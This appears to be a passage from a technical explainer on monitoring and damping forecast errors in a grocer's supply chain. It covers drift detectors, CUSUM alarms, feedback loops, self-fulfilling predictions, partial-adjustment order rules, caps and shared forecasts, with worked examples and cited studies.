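The sign of the error matters because an average of absolute errors is the same whether forecasts are ten cases too high or ten too low. The ratio of order variance to forecast variance detects changes in the ordering gain. Raising the gain from 1.2 to 2.0 raises the ratio from 1.44 to 4, even when the forecast has no bias. The ratio does not detect a constant bias, because a forecast that is ten cases too high every day raises every order by the same amount and leaves the variance of orders unchanged.

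If five functions each stray outside their usual range on one day in 100, independently of one another, three or more will do so on the same day about once in 280 years. When it happens, they therefore probably share a cause. The cause may be harmless, such as a bank holiday that raises orders, staffing and lorry bookings together, so it is better to compare each function with what the day's sales required, for example workers rostered against workers needed. If three functions are still too high by that measure, the forecast is the first thing to check.

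### A detector for changed inputs

The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, compares the mix of values in recent data with the mix in a reference period. Suppose 80% of the grocer's products normally sell at full price, 15% at a small discount and 5% at a deep one. This week the shares are 62%, 20% and 18%. For each group, the detector subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The three results are 0.046, 0.014 and 0.167, which add up to 0.227. This total would trigger an alarm under the common threshold of 0.2.

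Small samples can trigger the same alarm by chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that had not shifted. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two with 200. When records are sorted into ten groups and compared with a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the number of records, or 0.18 for 50 records. Collecting more records before each check fixes this, but that may take weeks for a slow-selling product.

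The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did better. It averaged fewer than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size, and when Singh gradually shifted people's ages by 20 years, it raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days. Maximum mean discrepancy, another detector, also gave few false alarms but detected almost nothing.

Checking many inputs increases the number of false alarms. If each of 14 independent inputs has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, at least one will raise a false alarm on about half of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of inputs, which makes real shifts harder to detect. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results give identical counts with and without it. The false alarm counts for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test are also well below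 what a 5% test should produce on even one input. A grocer would do better to run the detector on a past year without known problems and count the alarms.

### How well shift alarms predict lost accuracy

A correct alarm about changed inputs may still be useless, because many changes do no harm. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) tests this on simulated radio signals. A wireless receiver must estimate how a signal was distorted in transit, so transmitters include symbols that the receiver already knows. The researchers hid some of these symbols from an AI model, had it estimate the distortion at those points, and compared its estimates with the measurements there. They compared this direct check on the model's error with two kinds of shift alarm.

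| Alarm based on | Harmful periods flagged | Harmless periods flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | 38% | 31% |
| Changed activity inside the model | 58% | 34% |
| Error on the hidden symbols | 82% | 9% |

A period counted as harmful if the model's error was at least 50% above normal, and harmless if it was at most 20% above. If one period in ten were harmful and the rest harmless, only about 12% of input-shift alarms would occur in harmful periods, compared with half of the alarms from the direct check. Averaging over five periods improved the direct check, which then flagged 96% of harmful periods and 8% of harmless ones. But it also made the shift alarms flag more harmless periods (53–60%), because the additional data made them more sensitive to harmless changes.

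The percentages come from one small model in a simulation, so they do not carry over to sales forecasts, but evidence from other fields supports caution. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that the same detector can behave differently depending on the model and the shift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method designed to ignore harmless shifts by measuring how much sampled predictions can disagree on the new data. The method is guaranteed to catch harmful shifts only under certain assumptions about the shift.

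A harmful shift can have two quite different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because customers are losing interest, or because a failed link between two databases fills their activity records with zeros. Retraining may be the right response to a loss of interest, but a failed link needs to be repaired, and retraining on the zeros would be a mistake.

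Guessing the wrong cause of a shift can give a worse estimate of a model's accuracy than assuming that nothing has changed. Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, without using the new outcomes. A method that assumes the customers have changed was off by 0.01 when they had, but by 0.16 when the database link had failed. In the second case, assuming that the score hadn't changed gave an error of 0.09. When both problems occurred together, assuming no change was more accurate than either specialised method tested. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording faults inside the data pipeline, such as failed links and stale tables, then reproducing them on older data with known outcomes.

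The grocer learns each day's sales by the evening, so it can measure the error of a next-day forecast directly. Input detectors are more useful for forecasts made weeks ahead, whose errors take longer to appear, and for explaining known errors.

A model with lower forecast error can still lead to worse results. When Darabi and colleagues always switched to whichever method had the lower error, the receiver failed to decode 33–39% of data blocks, against 16–17% with a conventional method alone. The AI model's errors were smaller overall but of a kind that disrupted decoding more. The grocer should therefore track spoiled bread, empty shelves and overtime as well as forecast error.

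### A running total for lasting bias

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small errors that persist. Suppose the error in a store's daily bread forecast normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of ten cases. Each day, the monitoring software divides the signed error by ten, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total. The software resets the total to zero if it falls below zero and raises an alarm if it exceeds 5. For errors of +12, −3, +16 and +9 cases, the totals are 0.7, 0, 1.1 and 1.5. A second total with the signs reversed detects forecasts that are too low.

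*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on industrial quality control, gives the average time to an alarm for this rule and for a simpler one that triggers only when a single error exceeds three standard deviations. In the bread example, the averages are as follows.

| Lasting bias | Days to an alarm with CUSUM | Days to an alarm with the single-error rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
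| 5 cases | 38 | 155 |
| 10 cases | 10 | 44 |
| 30 cases | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects small biases much faster than a Shewhart chart and very large ones slightly slower, so factories often run both. One false alarm every 465 days may be acceptable for a single store, but at that rate a chain with 500 stores gets more than one a day. By a standard approximation, raising the threshold from 5 to 8 reduces this to about one every 19 days across the chain, but a ten-case bias then takes about 16 days to detect instead of ten.

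A fault in the shared model affects every store, so the grocer can also run a CUSUM on the average error across all stores. Random errors largely cancel in that average, so a common bias of ten cases would stand out almost at once. The grocer still needs separate totals for promotions and ordinary days, because opposite biases can also cancel, as in Katz's example.

The times in the table are calculated assuming that errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Darabi and colleagues also ran a CUSUM on their model's error, setting the threshold from the average and variance in 100 calibration periods. It met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 settings, but in the worst setting false alarms came five times too often, largely because very large errors were more common than the formula assumed. A threshold that allowed for them met the target in 128 settings, and in all 135 with 200 calibration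 periods. Detection delays with this threshold were typically 22% longer. Bread sales on a sunny bank holiday can produce the same kind of outlier, so the grocer should set the threshold from its own past errors.

After a repair, starting the total at 2.5 instead of zero helps check that the repair worked. If a ten-case bias remains, the average time to an alarm falls from 10.4 days to 6.4, and false alarms become only slightly more frequent.

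### Strong loops take longest to show their effect

These detection times apply to an error that stays the same size, but a loop makes it grow. If a constant error e enters on every cycle of a loop with gain g, the total error after k cycles is e(1 − gᵏ)/(1 − g). At a gain of 0.48, the total after three cycles is 1.71e, which is most of the eventual 1.92e. At 0.8, it is 2.44e, less than half of the eventual 5e. Reaching 90% of the final error takes four cycles at 0.48 and 11 at 0.8. Eleven cycles take 11 days for bread, but almost a year for a loop that runs through monthly retraining.

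The sales record also understates the error. In the first bread loop, a forecast that is ten cases too high leads to 4.8 extra cases sold from the markdown shelf, so it appears only 5.2 cases too high. In general, the extra sales offset a share g of the forecast's true excess, and the visible error after k cycles is e(1 − gᵏ). The next table shows the effect of a fault that adds ten cases to every forecast. Its last column applies the CUSUM with a threshold of 5 and leaves out random variation.

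| Loop gain | True excess on day 3 | Visible error on day 3 | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Day 11 |
| 0.48 | 17 | 9 | Day 12 |
| 0.80 | 24 | 5 | Day 17 |
| 1.00 | 30 | 0 | Never |

At a loop gain of 0.8, the forecast is 49 cases too high by the time the alarm sounds. At a gain of exactly 1, recorded sales rise as fast as the forecast, so an accuracy report shows no bias. Above 1, the forecast looks too low, and raising it to correct for that increases the error.

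The problem is much easier to see in orders than in the visible forecast error. With a loop gain of 0.8 and an ordering gain of 2.0, stores order 49 extra cases on day 3, when the visible forecast error is still only five cases. The grocer can also exclude the additional marked-down sales when scoring the forecast, although some of those customers would have bought bread at full price.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

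Medical researchers have studied this problem in more depth, because doctors act on predictions to prevent the predicted outcomes. Suppose a hospital's model raises alerts for 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of these deteriorations. The record then shows only 30 deteriorations among the 100 alerts. Because the 30 patients who were helped look like false alarms, the model appears to have been right 30% of the time instead of 60%.

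*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a model whose true accuracy stayed constant. When treatment became 16 percentage points more common, the measured share of correct alerts was off by about 65%, and the measured share of events the model caught by about 40%. A hospital that relied on these measurements might abandon a model because its success had made it look inaccurate.

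Their remedy is to estimate how many events the extra treatment prevented and add them back. Suppose that in the invented hospital, the share of patients who receive the treatment rises from 10% to 16% after the model's launch, and that treatment lowers the risk of deterioration by 50 percentage points among those treated. Treating the extra 60 patients prevents 30 events, and adding these to the 30 recorded ones gives the true figure of 60 in 100. In the simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones.

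The correction depends on knowing the effect of treatment, which is hard to estimate because doctors treat sicker patients more often and no test can prove that an analysis has allowed for every such difference. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient, so it would need adapting for a daily demand forecast. Ansari and colleagues doubt two alternatives. The first, adding treatment to the model as an input, can make the distortion worse because treated patients are often at higher risk. The second, a CUSUM designed to allow for treatment, became less effective in other researchers' simulations as doctors trusted the model more.

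Another remedy is to withhold the prediction from randomly chosen decisions and score the model only on those. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify once doctors rely on a model to protect patients, but few people would object to withholding a bread forecast. Each day, the grocer can pick a few stores at random, calculate their forecasts as usual, and set their orders and markdowns from last year's sales instead. If those stores don't run out, their sales measure demand without the forecast's influence. With independent errors and a standard deviation of ten cases, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-case bias takes about eight store-days, while a two-case bias takes about 200.

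Harmful predictions can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts using a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they are expected to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, even though its use has shortened lives.

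They prove that this can happen in a simple setting with two groups of patients and a previous policy that treated everyone alike. They also consider calibration, which means that 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the outcome. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has changed either no treatments or only ones that make no difference. Perfectly stable accuracy may therefore mean that a model does nothing useful.

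A grocer's forecast can also be self-fulfilling if it is too low. If customers want 100 loaves and the store stocks the 80 that the model predicted, it sells 80 and the visible error is zero, so a CUSUM on that error will not raise an alarm. Recording when the shelf emptied would show the problem, and so would the random stores if they held enough stock.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend tracking patients' outcomes and changes in treatment as well as the model's accuracy. Comparing outcomes before and after launch provides only weak evidence, because other things change in the meantime. They prefer a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers are given the model, others are not, and the two groups' patient outcomes are compared. A retailer could run a similar trial with groups of stores.

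### Tracing many alarms to one fault

If the bread forecast is wrong, the grocer may get separate alarms about orders, staffing, lorries and markdowns, and four teams may investigate separately. Grouping related alarms first avoids much of that work. Two alarms belong in the same group if the map has a route from one function to the other and the time between the alarms fits the known delay. The grocer can then use the gains to calculate how much of each alarm the forecast error explains. With an ordering gain of 1.2, a forecast that is ten cases too high explains 12 extra cases ordered. If the store orders 30 extra, the other 18 have a different cause, and closing the ordering alarm as a forecast problem would hide a second fault.

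When nobody has measured the gains, error logs can help estimate how errors spread. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a statistical model for this and tests it on a simulated automated vehicle. The vehicle detects objects separately with a camera and with laser scans, then combines the results to locate them. A log records when each module makes an error, but not whether the module was at fault or had received bad input.

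In the model, each module makes errors of its own at a constant rate. Each error in the previous stage raises that rate by an amount that fades over time. The probability that an error came from the previous stage is the added rate divided by the total rate. Suppose the rota software makes 0.02 errors a day by itself, and a forecast error adds 0.2 a day at first, an amount that halves every day. One day after a forecast error, the added rate is 0.1, so a rota error has a 0.1/0.12 chance, or 83%, of having come from the forecast. After five days the chance is only 24%. An algorithm estimates the rates by starting with a guess, calculating these probabilities for every error in the log, updating the rates to match, and repeating.

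To save computing time, Pan and colleagues split the log into shorter periods and ignored links between them. In a test with known answers, very short periods produced an estimated propagation strength of 0.25, below the true value of 0.30, and too high an estimate of the final module's own errors. Similarly, a grocer who looked for linked errors only within the same day would blame the warehouse for problems that began with last week's forecast.

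The vehicle test simulated seven weather scenarios, with 30 runs of 200 seconds in each. Pan and colleagues inserted detection errors at rates drawn from published studies of bad weather, fitted the model to the first 180 seconds, and predicted the number of location errors in the last 20. The model's predictions had the lowest average error in all seven scenarios, but simpler models that ignore propagation did about as well in the four with constant conditions. The model was clearly better in the three where snow, rain or fog came and went.

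This suggests that logs contain usable information about propagation, but predicting the number of errors is easier than finding the cause of each one. The model also assumes that errors move only forward from one stage to the next, so it cannot represent the bread loop. A shared cause, such as a heatwave that disrupts first the forecast and then the warehouse, can also look like propagation.

### Guidance from standards bodies

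*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and wider effects on society. The survey focuses on generative AI, but much of it also applies to forecasts.

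Rao and colleagues mostly report gaps in monitoring. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and that it was often unclear what to measure. The survey also lists detecting drift, keeping logs across distributed systems and capturing feedback between people and AI as unsolved problems. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The survey sets no thresholds and doesn't specify how to test whether errors grow between functions.

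Older industrial standards are more useful for setting thresholds. The fourth part of the international standard *Control charts* covers cumulative sums, including decision rules and how to calculate the average time to an alarm. The standard is general, so the user still has to decide which error to add up and whether to trust the outcome data. Medical regulators give less help with whether to trust the data. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring that US and European medicines regulators propose focuses on predictive performance, which would not expose a model like the one in the radiotherapy example.

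## Damping the response without hiding real change

Monitoring can take weeks to flag a faulty forecast, and the downstream functions keep acting on it until then. Damping limits the effect by making them respond less strongly or less quickly to the forecast. It also delays their response when customers have really changed their habits, so the grocer has to decide how much delay to accept.

### Closing part of the gap

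Under the order-up-to rule described earlier, the store orders one week's forecast demand, plus enough to bring its stock and goods on order up to the forecast for the other L − 1 weeks. Partial adjustment still orders the full week's forecast but closes only a fraction β of the gap between stock and goods on order and the L − 1 week forecast. Setting β = 1 gives the original rule.

In the earlier tinned tomatoes example, suppose L = 2 and the forecast stays at 100 cases a week. When customers buy 150 cases in week 1, the store has 50 cases in stock and on order instead of 100. With β = 0.5, it orders 125 cases, then about 113, then 106, which replaces the missing 50 cases over several weeks.

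Boute, Disney and colleagues (2006), in *An integrated production and inventory model to dampen upstream demand variability*, show that with a constant forecast, each order is a weighted average of the previous order and the latest demand:

Oₜ = (1 − β)Oₜ₋₁ + βDₜ

If demand is independent from week to week, the two terms are unrelated and their variances add up. The variance of orders therefore equals (1 − β)² times itself plus β² times the variance of demand. Solving for it gives β/(2 − β) times the variance of demand.

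When orders follow demand less closely, the store's stock has to absorb the difference. *Taming the bullwhip effect whilst watching customer service* (Disney, Farasyn and colleagues, 2006) derives the variance of stock as L + (1 − β)²/(β(2 − β)) times the variance of demand. The paper writes β as 1/Ti and leaves the weekly review out of the lead time, so its 1 + Tp is the L used here. The rule is stable when β is between 0 and 2, but values above 1 make orders vary more than demand.

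| β | Order variance | Stock variance added by damping | Total stock variance if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.33 |
| 0.25 | 1/7 | 9/7 | 3.29 |

Variances here are measured as multiples of the variance of demand. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 is worthwhile because it removes two thirds of the order variance and adds a sixth to the stock variance. Lowering it again to 0.25 removes much less order variance and adds much more stock variance. If the two variances cost the same, the best value of β is about 0.62.

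Disney and colleagues also calculate the safety stock for a product that sells 500 units per period on average, with a standard deviation of 100 and L = 3. To supply 99.5% of demand from the shelf, the retailer needs 316 units at β = 1, 332 at β = 0.5 and 438 at β = 1/6. They point out that β = 1/6 removes 90% of the order variance and requires extra stock equal to about a quarter of a period's average demand. This is 39% more safety stock than at β = 1.

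Real demand often has patterns that these formulas leave out. Disney and colleagues fitted a richer model to 15 demand patterns from Procter & Gamble and looked for the β that minimized the stock needed. In eight cases, that value also made orders steadier than the undamped rule did. In the other seven, it was above 1 and made orders swing more, because overreacting can reduce the stock needed when a rise in demand tends to last. Whether damping requires more stock therefore depends on the grocer's demand pattern.

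### Noise, bias and loops

Damping works well against random forecast errors. In the earlier example with steady demand and L = 6, forecast errors of about 5 cases made orders miss demand by about 42 cases. The typical miss falls to 20 cases with β = 0.5 and to 12 with β = 0.25.

Damping does not remove a lasting bias. If the warehouse moves its rota halfway each week towards the number the forecast implies, a forecast that is always 10% too high still leaves it more than 9% overstaffed after a month. With stock, damping makes the error larger. Suppose the tomato forecast is stuck at 110 cases a week while customers buy 100. Orders must eventually match sales, so the stock correction has to cancel ten unwanted cases every week. This takes a surplus of ten cases above the target at β = 1, but 40 at β = 0.25. Since the target is itself ten cases too high, the store ends up overstocked by 20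 cases without damping, 30 at β = 0.5 and 50 at β = 0.25.

In a feedback loop, damping slows the growth of an error but leaves its final size unchanged. Suppose the bread software moves each day's order only a fraction β of the way from yesterday's order to the newly calculated one. If the loop gain is g, the factor governing daily growth changes from g to 1 − β(1 − g). The next table uses the same ten-case fault and CUSUM alarm as before, with an ordering gain of 2.0, which makes the loop gain 0.8.

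| β | Forecast error on day 3 | Forecast error on day 10 | Alarm | Error at the alarm | Error settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 45 | Day 17 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 35 | Day 17 | 43 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 25 | Day 15 | 30 | 50 |

Halving the response therefore helps little by the time anyone notices. It also doesn't stabilize an unstable loop. With a loop gain of 1.2 and β = 0.5, the growth factor is 1.1, so the error keeps growing and takes until about day 18 to reach the size it would have reached on day 10 without damping.

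Damping can stabilize only the loops that overcorrect. At β = 0.5, a loop gain of −2 becomes a factor of −0.5, so the swings die out.

It matters what the software damps, because a badly placed delay can create swings of its own. Suppose a store is 60 cases short and counts everything on order. Closing a quarter of the remaining gap each day means ordering 15 extra cases, then 11, then 8, and the total never exceeds 60. If the software instead smooths the order itself, moving it a quarter of the way towards the calculated figure, the extra orders are 15, 23, 23, 17 and 8. By then the store has ordered 85 cases to fill a gap of 60 and has to cut back, and it later runs short again. The smoothed order still reflects a shortage that earlier orders have already covered. (Bread orders are safe from this particular problem because no stock carries over to the next day.)

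### Caps, dead bands and less frequent revision

Blunter methods can also damp a function. A cap limits the size of an order or how fast it can change, a dead band ignores small revisions, and a fixed schedule revises the forecast less often. To compare them, suppose a store needs 100 cases of bread a day and orders exactly what the forecast shows. In one test, the forecast reads 1,000 for a single day. In the other, demand rises permanently to 140 and the forecast immediately rises to match.

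| Method | Extra cases ordered after the one-day error | Cases short after the real rise |
|---|---|---|
| No damping | 900 | 0 |
| Half of each change (β = 0.5) | 900, spread over more than a week | 40 |
| Change of at most 10 cases a day | 10 | 60 |
| Order of at most 130 cases | 30 | 10 a day until someone raises the cap |
| Changes under 5 cases ignored | 900 | 0 |
| Forecast revised once a week | 0, or 6,300 if the error falls on revision day | 0 to 240 |

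Partial adjustment is a poor defence against one huge error in perishable goods, since the store still receives all 900 cases. Caps work much better against such an error but do nothing about small daily noise, which partial adjustment shrinks (by 42% at β = 0.5) and a dead band mostly removes. None of the methods in the table blocks the error from a forecast that is ten cases too high every day. A dead band of 12 cases would, but it would also block a real rise of 12.

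A cap on order size can hide a real change completely. If customers want 140 cases and the store may order only 130, it sells 130, and a model that learns from sales will soon forecast 130. The forecast then no longer exceeds the cap, so the cap seems to have no effect. To prevent this, the grocer needs to record the order the software would have placed without the cap and the time the shelf emptied.

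The same cap can limit the error in an unstable loop, which partial adjustment could not do. With an ordering gain of 3.0, the error in the bread loop grows without limit. If orders are capped at 30 cases above normal, the markdown shelf adds at most 12 cases to recorded sales, and the forecast error stops growing at 22 cases. As with the budget caps on AI agents, this works only if the cap does not depend on the forecast.

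Dead bands can miss a steady rise if the software compares each forecast with yesterday's. Demand could grow by four cases a day for ten days without triggering a change. Comparing the forecast with the last figure the function acted on avoids this, although the order then moves in jumps. The closest evidence that small revisions are often worthless concerns manual adjustments to computer forecasts. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that small adjustments of this kind often make forecasts less accurate, except when they allow for extreme events.

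Revising less often can cost more than it saves. Van Belle and colleagues simulated a seller of perishable goods who places an order three periods ahead and can change it twice, paying more for late changes. The seller could instead wait and order only once, using the last and best forecast. Waiting kept forecast revisions from affecting the order, but profits were 7–8% lower when margins were high and 17–20% lower when they were low, because the late order cost more per unit. A retailer whose supplier doesn't charge extra for short notice would not face that penalty.

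### Steadier forecasts from machine learning

Another option is to make the forecast itself steadier, which helps every function that uses it. In the simulation just described, Van Belle and colleagues compared two forecasters that were equally accurate at every stage. One approached the right answer from one side, while the other jumped from too high to too low. A seller who revised orders along the way earned 0.8–3.5% more profit with the steadier forecaster.

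Some of the movement in AI forecasts comes from randomness in training, not from changes in demand. Klee and Xia (2025), in *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning*, trained each of several models ten times on the same retail data, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training). For the least stable tenth of forecasts from single deep-learning models, the standard deviation between runs was at least 7–19% of the average, depending on the model and the data. Combining 12 models into one forecast cut this to 4–5%. The combination was also the most accurate on Walmart's data, but the single models were more accurate on an Ecuadorian grocer's data.

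A simple remedy is to average the new forecast for a given day with the previous forecast for that day, which is partial adjustment applied one step earlier. Van Belle and colleagues cite other researchers' findings that giving a small weight to the old forecast can improve both steadiness and accuracy. Their method instead trains a neural network with a penalty for revising its forecast for a given date. The method can focus on high-demand scenarios, which matter most for safety stock, and on two datasets it reduced revisions without much loss of accuracy.

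"Stability" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses it to mean how consistently a system predicts the same future day. In *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) use it to mean how smoothly predictions run from one day to the next. On Walmart data, a training penalty on day-to-day changes in the predictions reduced those changes by about 7% and increased error by at most 0.7%. Smoothing the finished predictions with a weight of 0.5 roughly halved the changes and increased error by about 2%.

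The second measure can mislead a grocer, because bread sales jump on Saturdays and a forecast that smooths out the jump will leave shelves empty. It is usually more useful to keep the forecast for a given Saturday steady from one update to the next, but this can also go too far. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) warns that overly stable forecasts may ignore valuable new information.

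### Smoothing in practice

Many firms already damp their responses, though their order records may not show it. In *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray and Mendelson (2015) studied 162 car models sold in North America. Production varied more than sales for 99% of them, which would normally suggest that hardly any manufacturer smooths production. Bray and Mendelson estimated how much production would have varied without deliberate smoothing. They found that manufacturers smoothed production by at least 5% for 75% of the models, and that production would otherwise have been 22% more variable on average.

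Production of the Dodge Neon was 290% more variable than demand, even though smoothing made it 14% less variable than it would otherwise have been. Manufacturers smoothed production partly by spreading their response to a change over many months, and partly by postponing it so that near-term plans stayed fixed. For the median American manufacturer, a last-minute change to the schedule was three times as costly as a comparable swing in stock, while a change made three months ahead was half as costly.

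Bray and Mendelson calculated the unsmoothed production rather than observing it. Their model explained only about 40% of the revisions to production plans, and they assumed that the unexplained part would have stayed the same without smoothing. The 22% figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that production varied more than sales.

In *A Pragmatic Approach to the Design of Bullwhip Controllers*, Zhou, Disney and Towill (2010) report on site visits to 59 supply chains. Schedulers smoothed demand in 17 of them, passed it on largely unchanged in 25, amplified it in 11, kept production level in two and responded chaotically in four. The survey compared schedules with demand, so by Bray and Mendelson's argument it probably missed some smoothing among the firms that amplified.

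A retailer has less reason to smooth its orders than a factory does, because the retailer holds the extra stock while its supplier gets the steadier work. Disney and Lambrecht (2008), in *On replenishment rules, forecasting and the bullwhip effect in supply chains*, respond that retailers also run warehouses and lorries, and that a supplier with lower costs may share the savings and deliver sooner.

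Boute and colleagues tested the last point in their 2006 model. The supplier makes every order from scratch in a factory that is busy 84% of the time, so a large order holds up the ones behind it. With moderately variable demand, lowering β from 1 to 0.4 cut the average lead time from 1.02 days to 0.78. The retailer's safety stock fell slightly, from 40.5 units to 40.1. When the calculation treated lead times as unaffected by the orders, safety stock rose from 17.3 units to 18.6. (Those levels are lower because that calculation also ignores the fact that large orders take longer to make.)

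In *A win–win solution for the bullwhip problem* (2008), Boute and colleagues fairly describe the result as good for both sides, but the retailer's saving was only 1–2% for all three demand patterns in the 2006 model, and stock rises steeply if β gets too low. The gain also depends on the retailer's orders being large enough to cause the queue. A grocer that buys 1% of a factory's output won't get faster deliveries by smoothing its orders. Smoothing is more promising at the grocer's own warehouse, which serves only its stores.

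### Choosing β and a cap for the grocer

The choice of β depends on the costs of swings in stock and orders. In *Designing replenishment rules in a two-echelon supply chain*, Boute, Disney and colleagues compare values of β by finding the cheapest safety stock and the cheapest production capacity for each, then adding up the costs. In their example, the best value was 0.6, and it fell to 0.4 when capacity and overtime cost twice as much. When capacity was fixed and orders had to queue, the retailer needed the least safety stock with a β of about 0.7.

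A simpler version is enough for tinned tomatoes. Suppose weekly demand has a standard deviation of 20 cases and L is 2. The grocer estimates that each case of standard deviation in stock costs £2 a week in storage and lost sales, and each case of standard deviation in orders costs £1 a week in warehouse overtime.

| β | Weekly cost | Weeks to close 90% of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £77 | 1 |
| 0.8 | £73 | 2 |
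| 0.6 | £72 | 3 |
| 0.4 | £74 | 5 |
| 0.2 | £84 | 11 |

The cheapest value is 0.6, but 0.8 is the better choice because it costs only £1 more and responds a week sooner. If overtime cost twice as much, the best value would be between 0.4 and 0.5, and the grocer would have a reason to accept the delay.

These costs assume independent demand and a constant forecast, so the grocer should also replay at least a year of real sales with β at 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The replay has to use the forecasts the model issued at the time, including its mistakes. It should also cover a period when demand really changed, such as the month after a competitor closed, and count the days on which shelves would have been empty. If 0.8 does badly in that month, the grocer can leave the tomatoes undamped.

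For bread, a cap on orders matters more than a low β, because surplus bread is wasted however slowly it arrives. The stores normally order 120 cases for a forecast of 100, and the test plan set a loss limit of 50 cases above normal. The cap has to be below that limit but high enough to cover likely customer demand. Suppose the highest genuine demand in three years, apart from holidays, was 135 cases. The software would have ordered 162 cases for that day, which is 42 above normal, so a cap of 45 above normal would allow that order and stay below the loss limit. The grocer can set separate caps for bank holidays in advance. If the orders needed for genuine peaks exceeded the loss limit, no fixed cap would work, and a person would have to approve large orders.

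The software should report every order that the cap reduces. A heatwave may explain one day of capped orders, but two in a row are a reason to check whether customers want more bread or the forecast is wrong.

Each function that uses the forecast needs its own cap. If the grocer had launched both the markdown and the shelf-space software, the cap of 45 would take effect on the fourth day and hold bread orders at that level. But the forecast would keep rising until it was 70 cases too high, because the shelf-space loop doesn't pass through the orders. The bakery rota has no cap, so it would include staff for all 70 extra cases.

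## Decoupling functions and breaking loops

Damping and caps leave every function connected to the same forecast, so the bakery, whose rota is uncapped, would still hire staff for 70 extra cases of bread. Decoupling weakens or removes that connection. Sharing one forecast keeps plans consistent and reduces distortion along a chain, but it carries an error in it into every function.

### The case for sharing

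In the earlier example, the lower bound on the growth in order variance fell from 9.53 to 6.28 when three successive businesses forecast from the same customer demand. Weisz, Herold and colleagues (2026), in *A collaborative analytics framework for artificial intelligence-based demand forecasting in supply chains*, tested data sharing between an Austrian snack manufacturer and a large grocery retailer. They produced three monthly forecasts for each of 87 products and compared them with the orders the retailer's warehouses placed from January to March 2025. Two forecasts used only the manufacturer's shipment records. The third used the retailer's records of shipments from its warehouses to stores, which are closer to what customers buy.

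| Forecast | Total absolute error (units) | Net over-forecast (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical method, manufacturer's data | 128,950 | 24,010 |
| Machine learning, manufacturer's data | 148,555 | 72,144 |
| Machine learning, retailer's data | 117,099 | 14,483 |

With the same machine-learning method, using the retailer's data cut forecast error by 21%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 36%. The paper also reports a 45% reduction, but that figure comes from scoring each forecast against a different series, so 21% is the fairer one. The 9% improvement over the old statistical method could be due to chance. The gains were concentrated in the best-selling products, and forecasts improved for only slightly more than half of all products. The study covers one pair of firms over three months, and two of the researchers work for the company that supplied the machine-learning forecasts.

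The two firms shared data, and only the manufacturer forecast from it. The result is therefore a good argument for giving every function access to the best demand data, but it doesn't show that every function should act on one model's output.

### How shared errors add up

The case against sharing a model is based on both experiments and how variances add. In one experiment, a shared error hurt a team of language-model agents far more than an error in one agent's input.

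Suppose n functions each have a random error with variance σ², in a common unit such as pounds over budget, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of the n variances plus the covariance ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

variance of the total = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For four functions with one shared error, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation of the total is 4σ. It is 3.16σ at ρ = 0.5 and 2σ if the errors are independent. Halving the correlation therefore gives less than half the possible reduction. The formula covers only random error. If four separate models each overestimate by ten cases, the total is 40 cases too high regardless of the correlation.

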